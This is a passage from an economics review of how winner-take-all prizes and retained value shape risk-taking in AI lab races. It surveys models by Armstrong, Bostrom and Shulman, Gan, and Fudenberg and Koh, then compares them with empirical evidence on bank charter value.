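Cabral (2000) showed in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* that a laggard may even choose a method it knows is worse. Suppose the leader's method works 60 per cent of the time. If the laggard copies it, and it works for both firms or for neither, the laggard stays behind. A different method that works only 30 per cent of the time, independently of the leader's, puts the laggard ahead whenever it works and the leader's fails, which happens 12 per cent of the time. However, the leader's advantage tends to grow when the laggard chooses the worse method.

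In all this work, companies gamble on whether their research will succeed. An unreliable method is not necessarily dangerous, since most failed research projects hurt only their investors. The argument applies to safety only if the gamble also puts the company's survival at risk, as going fast does in the condition derived earlier.

That condition gives laggards a further reason to take risks. A disaster ends a firm's chance of winning the prize, but a laggard's chance is already very small. Suppose going fast adds five percentage points to either firm's chance of winning, taking the leader from 90 to 95 per cent and the laggard from 2 to 7 per cent. Each has a 98 per cent chance of surviving if it is careful. If a firm gets nothing unless it wins, the leader will go fast only if doing so carries a chance of ruin below about 7 per cent, whereas the laggard will accept up to 72 per cent.

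Retained value changes this a great deal. If the prize is twice retained value, the limits become about 5 per cent for the leader and 11 per cent for the laggard. A losing lab with a comfortable business to protect may therefore be nearly as careful as the leader, while one with no other business has little reason to be. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind in a laboratory version of an AI race chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead.

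A laggard can also give up. Gilbert describes models in which a firm is certain to make the discovery once it has done enough research. In these models, a firm that falls far enough behind may as well drop out, and the leader can carry on as if it were alone. When discovery is uncertain, a laggard has more reason to stay and may work harder. Gilbert also discusses simulations by Doraszelski (2003) in which a leader with a lot of accumulated knowledge sometimes cuts its spending while the follower spends more to catch up.

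A leader is not always careful, either. Cabral and Anderson give a condition under which both players take risks while neither is far ahead, so that one of them soon becomes dominant. If the top few labs are nearly level, they may all lack the caution that comes with a safe lead.

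## What models of AI races say about the prize

In the models discussed so far, a firm that gambled and lost ruined only itself. Models of AI races add the risk of a disaster that would destroy every competitor's value, whoever caused it. A lab that slows down therefore makes its rivals safer as well as itself, but a rival that keeps going can still ruin them both.

### A prize of 1

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple model of an AI race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes it as follows. Each firm has a capability, which is how quickly it could develop transformative AI if it took no precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The firm with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the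 probability of avoiding a disaster. If the winner chose 0.4, there is a 60 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves every firm with nothing.

If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − e, where e is the loser's "enmity", or how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, so losing is worth 0. At 0.4, it is 40 per cent as bad, so losing is worth 0.6.

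Suppose the firms know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up will therefore accept defeat only if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The highest safety level the leader can maintain is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is enmity, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. A narrow lead or strong enmity makes the race dangerous. Bova and colleagues give a formula for the average risk. For two firms with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, it gives a 23 per cent chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5 and 42 per cent when it is 1. For five firms with an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 45 per cent.

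Because winning always pays 1, the model seems to ignore the size of the prize. But the size matters through enmity. If winning is worth W and losing is worth L, the runner-up compares W(s − Δ) with Ls, and the same steps give e = 1 − L/W. For a firm that cares only about money, W is B + Π and L is B, so

e = Π/(B + Π).

If the retained value is 20 and the prize is 60, enmity is 0.75, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the prize doubles, the leader's safety level falls to 0.35. It never falls below 0.3, the size of the lead, however large the prize becomes. Doubling the prize and the retained value together changes nothing, as with the single company in the previous section.

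Enmity need not be about money, though. A firm that expects a rival to misuse the technology would have high enmity even if there were no profits, and would cut safety as much as a firm with equal enmity that wanted the profits. In this model, then, a lab's cuts to safety do not show whether it wants the prize or fears a rival winning it.

### Sharing the prize

If the gap between winning and losing causes the danger, narrowing the gap should reduce it. Bova and colleagues added a windfall clause to the model. Under this clause, proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues (2020), AI developers promise in advance to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes.

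Suppose enmity is 0.5, the winner has promised to donate half the prize, and each firm values a donated pound at 60 per cent of a pound it keeps. Winning is now worth 0.8 (0.5 kept, plus 0.3 for the value of the donation). Losing is worth 0.55, up from 0.5, because the losers prefer the donation to the winner keeping the money. The effective enmity falls to 1 − 0.55/0.8, or about 0.31, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.64. If the winner gives away everything, winning and losing are worth the same, and the leader can be completely safe.

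Firms may gain from a windfall clause, since each gives up part of a prize it might not have survived to collect. Bova and colleagues find that the gain is larger when the race is more dangerous. They also recognise a serious weakness: a firm with a windfall may be powerful enough to disrupt any legal attempt to make it pay. Their clause takes effect only if every competitor signs.

In Bova and colleagues' model, a windfall clause has no effect on safety if the firms don't care at all about the good causes, because it lowers the payoffs from winning and losing in the same proportion. Both payoffs fall because the loser's payoff is a share in the benefits of the winner's success. A loser with its own business would keep that business whatever the winner gave away. In the earlier example with B = 20 and Π = 60, giving away half the prize would cut enmity from 0.75 to 0.6, even if the firms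 placed no value on the causes. A windfall clause might therefore do more to improve safety among labs with substantial retained value than the model implies.

### What a month of delay costs a lab

Gan's model of the race is numerical and uses retained value and the prize directly. The labs in his model are in a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides once what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Gan sets the share for safety research at 5 per cent, and the lab uses the rest to serve customers.

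Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability arrives, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer. In Gan's baseline, the extra time is usually worth it because a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. Without that progress, neither racing labs nor a cartel of labs would have a reason to delay.

Gan measures danger by the hazard, which is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. Hazards add up over the takeoff period to a cumulative hazard H, and the chance of surviving is e^(−H). A cumulative hazard of 1.39, for instance, means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Each of the N labs contributes one Nth of the industry's hazard. A lab that arrives after T months, at a monthly discount rate of r, expects

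e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ),

where p is again its chance of winning the prize. Each month of head start over a rival multiplies the lab's odds against that rival by e^κ. At Gan's contest sensitivity of κ = 0.075, a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5, and a lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning instead of one third. So the contest is far from decided by a small lead. Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, similarly describes competitive pressure as the slope of the chance of winning against investment. The slope is flat in a lottery, and flat for a firm so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference, but it can be steep when rivals are level.

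In the earlier example, three evenly matched labs each had a retained value of 20 and competed for a prize of 60, so each lab was worth 40 before allowing for risk and delay. At a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, a month's delay costs a lab 0.1 in interest. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it another 1. The total cost is 1.1, or 2.75 per cent of the lab's value.

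In return, the lab makes a catastrophe less likely. But it controls only a third of the hazard. If a month's delay by all three labs would cut cumulative hazard by V, a month's delay by one of them cuts it by V/3. The lab will wait only if V/3 is at least 2.75 per cent, so V must be at least 8.25 per cent. In general, V must be at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent, which Gan reports as 8.3. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.5 comes from what Gan calls the hazard externality, in which each lab ignores two thirds of the benefit of its own delay. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5.

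If a rule set one pace for all the labs, a much smaller reduction in hazard would justify a delay, because the labs together would count the whole reduction and none would lose ground to another. If they chose the rule to maximise their total profit, they would accept another month's delay whenever it cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 per cent, about a thirty-third of the cut that would justify a lab delaying alone.

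In Gan's baseline, the racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they finish in 69 months and the risk is about 6 per cent. But that rule cuts capability research to 0.06 per cent of computing power, and no government is likely to impose anything so severe. If the rule can delay arrival by at most a year, the risk falls only to 47 per cent.

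Gan's results for three prize shares, with contest sensitivity unchanged, show how much the relative size of the prize matters:

| Prize share (π) | Prize as a multiple of retained value | Reduction in hazard needed to justify a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 4.5% | 8.4% | 48.7% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75.0% |
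| 0.75 | 9 | 12.0% | 95% | 81.4% |

Raising the prize from one to three times retained value adds 26 percentage points to the risk, and raising it to nine times adds only 6 more. The second increase adds less because the labs have run out of computing power to divert to research and the race is already so dangerous that going faster adds less risk.

### How much Gan's numbers can show

Gan says these figures are illustrations, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then works out how sensitive the contest would have to be for them to choose this. Because the model assumes this behaviour, it can show how strongly the prize would have to attract labs if they were racing at that speed with that much at risk, but it can't be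 evidence that labs race for the prize.

Even this calculation determines only the product of contest sensitivity and the prize share, κπ, which is about 0.0375. A prize share of 0.25 with a sensitivity of 0.15 would produce the same race as a share of 0.75 with a sensitivity of 0.05. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by six in the first case and by less than two in the second. If the prize share turned out to be larger than Gan assumed, but the labs were going no faster, it would follow that speed mattered less for winning the prize.

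How much of the risk is attributed to the prize also depends on which cause is removed first. If arriving early stopped affecting the odds but labs still ignored their rivals' share of the hazard, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If labs instead began by counting all the hazard from their own research, while still competing for the prize, the risk would fall to 33 per cent, and ending the contest afterwards would supply only 39 per cent of the total improvement. The two causes multiply each other, because a lab that counts a third of its hazard gives every private gain from speed three times the weight relative to the hazard. Gan also reports the average of the two orders, 65 per cent.

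All these figures fall if AI is less dangerous. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the improvement if it is counted first, 20 per cent if it is counted second and 44 per cent on average. Below about 11.8 per cent, ordinary impatience and the hazard externality are enough, without the contest, to make labs go at least as fast as Gan assumes they do.

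This is perhaps the most important qualification, because many people in the field think the risk is that low. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 per cent. He argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, and he may be right. But a lab acts on its managers' own estimate, and if they think a catastrophe is unlikely, they would hurry even without a winner-take-all prize.

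### One lab's restraint and a common rule

If only one of the three labs in Gan's model adopted the pace set by the common rule, its rivals would cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. That 18-point fall is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

When one lab slows down, its rivals may either slow down too or speed up. They become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, but a further head start may also be worth more to them. Gan finds that, for small changes, rivals slow down if the ratio of the prize to retained value is above N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is below. With three labs the threshold is 3, which is also the ratio in his baseline, so slight restraint by one lab would not change the others' speed. A larger prize makes all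 the labs faster to begin with, but it also makes them more inclined to slow down when a rival does.

In Gan's model, each lab moves faster when it has more competitors. With the prize still at three times retained value, two labs spend 11 per cent of their computing power on capability research, three spend 50 per cent and four spend 95 per cent. Gan assumes here that the industry's total hazard at any given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

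Open publication would have the opposite effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up the whole industry. Gan shows that labs would then voluntarily choose the pace a common rule would set. He treats immediate publication as an ideal case because in practice labs publish late, keep some findings private and worry about foreign competitors.

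If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the risk from racing would fall only to 53.6 per cent, and the labs would offset some of the benefit by going faster. For this reason Gan expects little change of pace from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies promised safety controls and outside audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, though it may make each month of research safer.

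Gan acknowledges that the labs in his model choose one research share and never change it, so they can't react to a rival's breakthrough or punish a broken promise. He also acknowledges that the model doesn't count what labs earn before the takeoff ends, so "retained value" is only what the survivors receive at the end. A lab with a large income today might be more cautious than the labs in the model, because it would risk losing that income.

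### Rivals who watch each other

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, since each lab would gain by breaking it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion because firms in their model can see and respond to each other's moves.

In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The safety threshold advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or behind the threshold. Once it goes past, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further past the threshold.

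No single prize goes to a winner. Each firm earns a flow of profit equal to

exp(αA − βA′),

where A is its own capability and A′ is its rival's. A higher α means that a firm's profits grow faster with its own progress, and a higher β means that they shrink faster with its rival's. Because the profits are exponential, their level cancels out of every comparison, so neither firm would change its pace if both earned ten times as much at every level of capability.

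The growth of profits affects whether firms race. Suppose the hazard is constant once the leader has passed the safety threshold. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gains extra profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than this, both firms do better racing together than pacing together. In the kind of equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, firms that are level at the threshold then do not pace forever. In this case, the firms would race even if they could sign a binding agreement, so their rivalry is not the cause of the racing.

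A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is more than (1 − g)(α − β) because its slower progress doesn't slow the rival. The trap appears when the hazard is between these two values, where racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm would prefer that both pace, but will race if it expects the other to. When the hazard is above (1 − g)α, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't, so racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium.

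In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The two values are then 0.5 and 1, and their measure of the hazard, 0.9, lies between them. If a firm with a small lead slows down until a racing rival catches up, it ends with about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start, so it races. If α were 3, the values would be 1 and 1.5, and pacing would no longer be possible with a constant hazard of 0.9, which is below both. Raising β instead lowers the first value and leaves the second unchanged. Pacing becomes possible at lower hazards because racing together yields less when each firm's progress hurts the other more.

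A larger prize in this model would therefore have to mean profits that rise more steeply with capability.

If the hazard can never rise above (1 − g)α and each firm prefers permanent pacing to permanent racing, the threat of a future race is enough to keep firms pacing. Both go slowly as long as both always have, and if either speeds up, they race forever. But each firm must be able to notice when the other speeds up. A lab that keeps a new model hidden for some time before release can build a lasting lead. At intermediate hazards, pacing survives only if the delay before rivals find out is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a lab's internal progress could shorten this delay.

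Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety improves on a fixed schedule without anyone spending anything on it, which may make pacing look easier than it is. If safety researchers need the newest AI systems to learn anything useful, a pause would improve safety less than Fudenberg and Koh assume. The same objection applies to Gan.

### Racing at a loss, and waiting for a rival

In Gan's model, the worst outcome for a lab is to end up with nothing, so taking part always has a positive expected value. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, finds that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where the first two work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it "may as well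 participate and hope to be the one that wins".

A large enough prize can lead a firm to join a race to build AGI even if it would much prefer that nobody built it. Suppose that if the firm stays out, its rivals have a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which it would lose 100, so it expects to lose 60. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 65 per cent, but if there is no disaster, it has a one in four chance of winning 100. It then expects to lose 65 and gain 8.75, and it joins because the net loss of 56.25 is smaller than 60. With a prize of only 50, it would stay out, because the expected gain of about 4.4 would be less than the extra expected loss of 5.

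In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation, but whether this raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make development safer when there are fewer firms, because developers can then do more safety work alongside their research. If so, investors' enthusiasm could reduce the danger in a small industry and increase it in a crowded one. The school also reports that if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. According to Gan, this holds only when the prize is large enough relative to retained value.

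In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that each decide whether to release a finished system now or test it for another period. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the later market. An unsafe system can do great harm, but the firm that released it pays for only part of the harm and can then withdraw the system.

Suppose two firms' systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 20 per cent chance that they are unsafe. Releasing early earns a firm 10 if its system is safe and costs it 50 in damages if not, an average loss of 2. Testing would show whether the systems are safe in time for the next period, when the market will be worth 100 if they are. The firms split that equally if they released at the same time; otherwise, the first to release gets 70 and the other gets 30.

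If both wait, each expects 40. If one releases early, it expects 54 and the other 24. If both release early, each expects 38. Each firm does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release early and end up worse off than if both had waited.

In this example, unlike in the models above, the level of profit affects whether firms hurry. If the later market were worth only 10 in total, the extra market share from going first would be worth 1.6 on average, less than the expected loss of 2, and both firms would wait. They hurry once the market is worth more than 12.5. Because the damages are a fixed sum, they deter a firm less when it has more to win.

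Choi and colleagues also find that firms may wait too long. If tests are unreliable, a firm learns much more about whether the technology is safe from a rival's release than from its own tests, so each would like the other to go first. For a given first-mover advantage, firms release too early when the technology is fairly likely to be safe and too late, judged by their joint profits, when the risk is higher. When the risk is very high, they are right to hold back. A larger first-mover advantage makes a premature release more likely. Greater similarity between the two systems does too, because going first pays off mainly when both turn out to be safe and there is a rival to beat. Sometimes a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by "fear of missing out".

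### What drives the differences

| Model | What firms choose | What winning pays | What a disaster costs | Effect of a larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Level of safety | 1, against 1 − e for losers | Everything, for all firms | Less safety, if losers' payoffs stay the same |
| Gan | Share of computing power for research | B + Π, against B for losers | Everything, for all firms | Faster, if the prize grows relative to B |
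| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed at every moment | Higher profits while ahead | All future profits of both firms | None from higher profits alone; faster if profits rise more steeply with a firm's own progress |
| *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* | Division of resources between speed and safety | The value of reaching AGI first | Harm even to firms that stayed out | A stronger reason to take part, even at an expected loss |
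| Choi and colleagues | When to release | A larger share of the later market | Damages for part of the harm | Earlier release |

In all the models, firms have a reason to hurry when the winner gets much more than the losers and speed helps a firm win. The models differ on whether a richer industry is more dangerous, depending on what a firm loses in a disaster. If it loses everything, larger profits increase the gain from winning and the loss from disaster in proportion, so the incentive to hurry doesn't change. If it loses a sum that doesn't grow with the firm, larger profits favour haste. Real labs face both kinds of risk. A lab that doubles in value, with the same prize share, has no new reason to gamble with its own existence, but it might worry less about an accident that would end in a lawsuit it could afford.

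The models also differ on whether greater danger slows the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough hazard does, because a leader that pauses makes everyone safer, itself included. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan treats the competition between the United States and China as a contest over who deploys first. In this model a catastrophe would also ruin the side that waited, so the prospect of one does not affect the decision to go first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another version of Tan's paper, concludes that a higher risk of catastrophe does not halt the race. Which model fits better depends on whether a lab thinks holding back would prevent a disaster or only leave someone else to cause it.

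The models also differ on the effect of knowing rivals' progress. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that firms often race more dangerously when they know one another's capabilities, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, firms choose their level of safety only once, so a firm that learns its lead is small can respond only by cutting back on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also use the information to detect that a rival has sped up and respond before its lead is too large for a response to matter.

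## Whether expected growth makes banks careful

The race models' results depend heavily on how much of a firm's value it keeps by surviving and how much it gets only by winning. Nobody can observe that split for an AI lab. Banks allow a partial test, because investors have sometimes valued them for steady profits and sometimes for expected growth, and economists have decades of data on the risks banks took.

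### What a share price measures

Most of the studies estimate charter value much as Keeley did, with Tobin's q, the market value of a firm's assets divided by their book value, which is their value in the firm's accounts. For a bank, researchers usually add the stock market value of its shares to the book value of its debts, then divide by the book value of its assets. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 92 in its accounts, which leaves a book value of 8 for the owners. If its shares have a market value of 14, its Tobin's q is (14 + 92)/100, or 1.06. Other researchers divide the market value of the shares by the owners' book value, which gives a market-to-book ratio of 14/8, or 1.75.

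Investors are paying 6 for something that isn't in the accounts, but neither ratio shows what it is. It might be the profit from depositors who accept low interest out of habit, which is what Marcus and Keeley meant by charter value. It might be hope that the bank will grow, or general enthusiasm for shares. It might also be the benefit of an expected government rescue, which lets a very large bank borrow cheaply. Another difficulty, which Keeley recognised, is that if deposit insurance is too cheap, taking more risk can itself raise the value of a bank's shares.

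Even the quality of supervision affects a bank's market-to-book ratio. When the Federal Reserve unexpectedly reduced its off-site supervision of small banks, their ratios fell by 7 per cent, according to Bisetti (2019). The banks had to spend more on monitoring their own managers, who also took more for themselves.

The mixture matters because caution protects only some kinds of value. Suppose investors value each of two banks at 40 more than its books show. The first bank will earn all of this from its existing depositors. The second will earn 10 that way and the other 30 only if it grows very fast, which it can do only by lending to weak borrowers. Such lending would give either bank a 15 per cent chance of ruin.

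The first bank lends carefully because risky lending would endanger 40 for perhaps a few extra units of profit. The second takes the risk because it is worth 10 if it is careful and 34 on average if it isn't (85 per cent of 40). Both have the same Tobin's q and would lose the same amount by failing. But the charter argument assumes that a careful bank keeps what it has, and the second bank would give up three quarters of its value by being careful.

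Another reason to doubt Tobin's q as a measure of charter value is that it rose a lot in the 1990s and afterwards, although deregulation was still exposing American banks to more competition, which should have lowered their charter values. Using US data from 1988 to 2008, Jones, Miller and Yeager (2011) concluded in *Charter Value, Tobin's Q and Bank Risk During the Subprime Financial Crisis* that the ratio is a poor guide to the amount of charter value, though it can still rank banks by it. They think true charter values fell throughout that period, which contributed to the risk-taking that led to the 2008 crisis. If they are right, the crisis supports the charter argument after all, because the banks had less to lose than their share prices implied.

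### Valuable banks that took more risk

In *An Analysis of Bank Charter Value and Its Risk-Constraining Incentives*, Saunders and Wilson (2001) used panel regressions, which follow many banks over time, and found evidence that charter value may itself come from risky activities. Charter values rise in economic expansions because investors see opportunities for growth. Valuable banks can then raise money from shareholders more easily, so they have more capital relative to their assets. In contractions, the relationship between charter value and capital may reverse. A researcher who looked only at expansions could therefore mistake easy access to shareholders' money for prudence.

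The early American evidence tends to support the charter argument. Park and Peristiani estimated the level of risk at which a bank's owners gain more from shifting losses to the deposit insurer than they stand to lose in charter value. They found that even in the troubled years from 1986 to 1992, the incentive to gamble was mainly confined to a small fraction of institutions.

The effect then seems to have faded. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, studied American banking companies from 1986 to 2003. Charter value clearly restrained risk in the earlier years, when it was low on average, but did so less in the later years, when it was much higher. They suggest that it was less needed as a restraint because banks had more capital and new rules made risky banks pay more for their funds. The source of charter value may also have mattered. It came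 mainly from size and efficiency, and had no systematic connection with traditional loans or most kinds of deposit.

Evidence from the years just before the 2008 crisis fits the charter argument less well. Among 853 listed banks in 28 OECD countries, a higher Tobin's q went with more risk from 2000 to 2006 at very large banks (those with assets above $20 billion) and at large American and European banks. The pattern appeared mostly at the very large banks and at large banks with high-growth strategies. After the crisis it reversed, and banks with a higher q were safer.

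Pooling the years 2000 to 2013 hides this reversal. Over the whole period, a rise of one standard deviation in Tobin's q went with a 7 per cent fall in banks' exposure to market crashes, and most other measures of risk showed no clear change. From those averages alone, one would conclude that charter value made banks slightly more careful.

These measures of risk, such as how far a bank's shares fell on the stock market's worst days, came from share prices. Shares that depend on distant growth may fall further on such days even if the bank's loans are no riskier, so some of the link before the crisis may reflect how investors valued the banks. Risk-taking may also have raised the banks' value. The calculations were meant to allow for this by predicting each bank's Tobin's q from its value a year earlier, its market share and its tangible assets. But if a bank was already taking risks a year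 earlier, those risks might have raised its earlier value too.

De Nicolò rejects the charter hypothesis for American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023. He found that a higher franchise value predicted less capital and a greater risk of insolvency. *Bank Risk and Bank Rents*, an earlier paper by De Nicolò and Zotova (2022), covered 1,136 listed banks in 25 advanced economies from 1985 to 2017. It measured risk by distance to insolvency, which is roughly how far a bank's assets would have to fall to make it insolvent, relative to how much they usually fluctuate. When Tobin's q was above about 1, meaning that investors were paying something for future profits, a higher q predicted more risk.

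Growth may not be the whole explanation. DeNicolo' and Zotova separated a bank's growth prospects, measured by how fast its assets were growing, from several kinds of rent, including those from market power and government guarantees. Each kind of rent was associated with a higher Tobin's q. That doesn't prove that rents led to risk-taking, because if rents and growth prospects both raise Tobin's q, and Tobin's q predicts risk, growth prospects could still account for all of the risk.

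In De Nicolò's theoretical models, too, a valuable charter gives a bank a reason to be careful, but more valuable banks aren't necessarily safer once the models include competition and conflicts between owners and managers. The calibrations by DeNicolo' and Zotova are less favourable to the charter argument, because they show charter value making banks safer only if rents are unrealistically high.

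### Borrowing against a safe business

Some of the banks that took the largest risks before 2008 had secure profits. The Swiss bank UBS earned a stable return of over 30 per cent on the capital in its wealth management business. In two years it built up a large portfolio of credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. It lost more than $50 billion in 2008 and needed a rescue. AIG, an insurer with the highest credit rating, lost more than $100 billion after selling similar contracts.

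Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2019), in *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking*, explain this by letting banks choose the size of their gambles, which the usual charter argument treats as fixed. In their model, a bank has a safe core business and can also borrow to make risky investments. A more profitable core lets it borrow more.

Suppose two banks have each put 100 into their core business, which earns the first bank 12 and the second 20. A side bet gains 5 per cent nine times out of ten and otherwise loses the whole stake, which would ruin either bank. If each can bet exactly 40, the first bank's owners expect 0.9 × (12 + 2) = 12.6, which is more than 12, so they gamble. The second bank is more profitable, and its owners don't gamble, because they expect 0.9 × (20 + 2) = 19.8, which is less than 20.

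Now suppose lenders decide how much each bank can bet. They worry that the owners could divert a tenth of the bank's assets to themselves, so they lend only as long as the owners expect to make at least that much by running the bank properly. The first bank can then borrow about 15, and the possible winnings are too small to justify risking its 12. The second can borrow about 145. Its owners expect 24.5 if they gamble and 20 if they don't, so now only the more profitable bank gambles.

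An earlier version of the paper, *Franchise value and risk-taking in modern banks* (2014), gives the general conditions. Let F be the profit from a core business of 100, s the chance that the bet succeeds, g the gain per unit bet, and b the share of assets that the owners could divert. The bet is worth making only if it is larger than

(1 − s)F/(sg),

and lenders will allow it only up to

(sF − 100b)/(b − sg).

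Both limits rise with F. In the example, each extra unit of core profit raises the smallest worthwhile bet by about 2 and the largest possible bet by about 16.

The example ignores interest, which is reasonable if a government guarantee keeps the bank's borrowing cheap whatever it does. Martynova and colleagues show that the effect can persist even when lenders charge for risk. The effect is stronger when the lenders who fund the bet are repaid before the bank's older creditors. They also show that a bank may work harder to make its core business profitable so that it can gamble more on the side. A well-run core business is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the bank is prudent.

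Martynova and colleagues point out that the high profits at UBS and AIG came from the relatively safe parts of the business, which suggests that the companies weren't profitable only because they took risks. They also doubt that the banks simply failed to see the danger, since there is evidence that mortgage lenders knew of the risks. These replies are reasonable, but a few famous failures can't show how often secure profits lead to larger gambles. A bank also has to be able to borrow a great deal before this effect outweighs the ordinary reason for caution.

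### When banks have secure profits to protect

Two studies of more recent years support the charter argument. In *Franchise Value Matters*, Kawamoto, Matsuda and colleagues (2023) examined lending to millions of small and medium-sized Japanese firms under Basel III, the international rules that raised banks' capital requirements after the crisis. They identified firms that paid low interest given their weak finances. Banks had increased lending to these firms more than to others, partly because of low interest rates and partly because of growing competition.

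Well-capitalised banks with low profits increased such lending more than poorly capitalised banks. If having more of the owners' money at stake were enough to make a bank careful, the opposite should have happened. Kawamoto and colleagues conclude that future franchise value matters more than present capital. Their evidence comes from banks whose ordinary business had poor prospects, so it shows the effect of shrinking secure profits but doesn't show that the hope of rapid growth would have made the same banks careful.

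*The Deposit Franchise and the Risk-Taking Channel of Monetary Policy* (Duque Gabriel, Li and Uppal, 2025) avoids the problems of share prices by looking at how much of a rise in interest rates banks pass on to their depositors. When the central bank raises its rate by one percentage point, a bank that passes on a quarter of the rise gains 0.75 a year on every 100 of deposits, while one that passes on three quarters gains 0.25. The first bank's future profits rise more, so it has more to lose by failing and should become more careful.

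They tested this on 4.9 million quarterly loan records from 24 large American banking groups between 2015 and 2024. After an unexpected rate rise, the banks that usually passed on less of a rise to depositors cut the risk of their lending more, and the difference lasted for the two years they examined. Because they compared different banks' loans to the same firm in the same quarter, differences between borrowers can't explain the result. One weakness is that they measured risk using each bank's own estimate of the borrower's chance of default. The average effect is also modest. An unexpected rise of one percentage point lowers that estimate by about 0.08 percentage points, from an average of about 0.8 per cent.

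This is probably the best evidence that charter value works as Marcus described. It concerns profits from depositors the bank already has. The evidence against the charter argument mostly uses Tobin's q, which also includes expected growth, and the trouble before 2008 was concentrated at very large banks and fast-growing ones. Most plausibly, secure profits make banks somewhat more careful, unless the banks can borrow heavily against those profits, and expected growth has this effect much less reliably.

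### A bank and a frontier lab

Much of a bank's charter value can come from customers it already has, but most of the profits investors expect from a frontier lab depend on future growth. In this respect, a lab is more like the fast-growing banks of 2000 to 2006 than a bank with loyal depositors. This would be less true if a lab built a large business whose customers stayed even when a rival had a better model.

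A bank loses its charter value if it fails. A lab could also lose its value through a disaster, but it could lose most of that value without harming anyone if investors stopped believing in its growth. Extra months of safety testing make a disaster less likely, but they may make investors more likely to lose confidence.

Rank matters less to a bank. Size does bring advantages, and Furlong and Kwan report that the ten largest American banking companies increased their share of the industry's assets from 35 per cent in 1992 to 61 per cent in 2004. The largest may also have gained from the belief that the government would not let them fail. But several banks can benefit from that belief at once, and the fifth-largest doesn't need to overtake the fourth to keep its depositors. By contrast, if the investors whom Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe are right about AI, the second-best lab will earn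 far less than the best.

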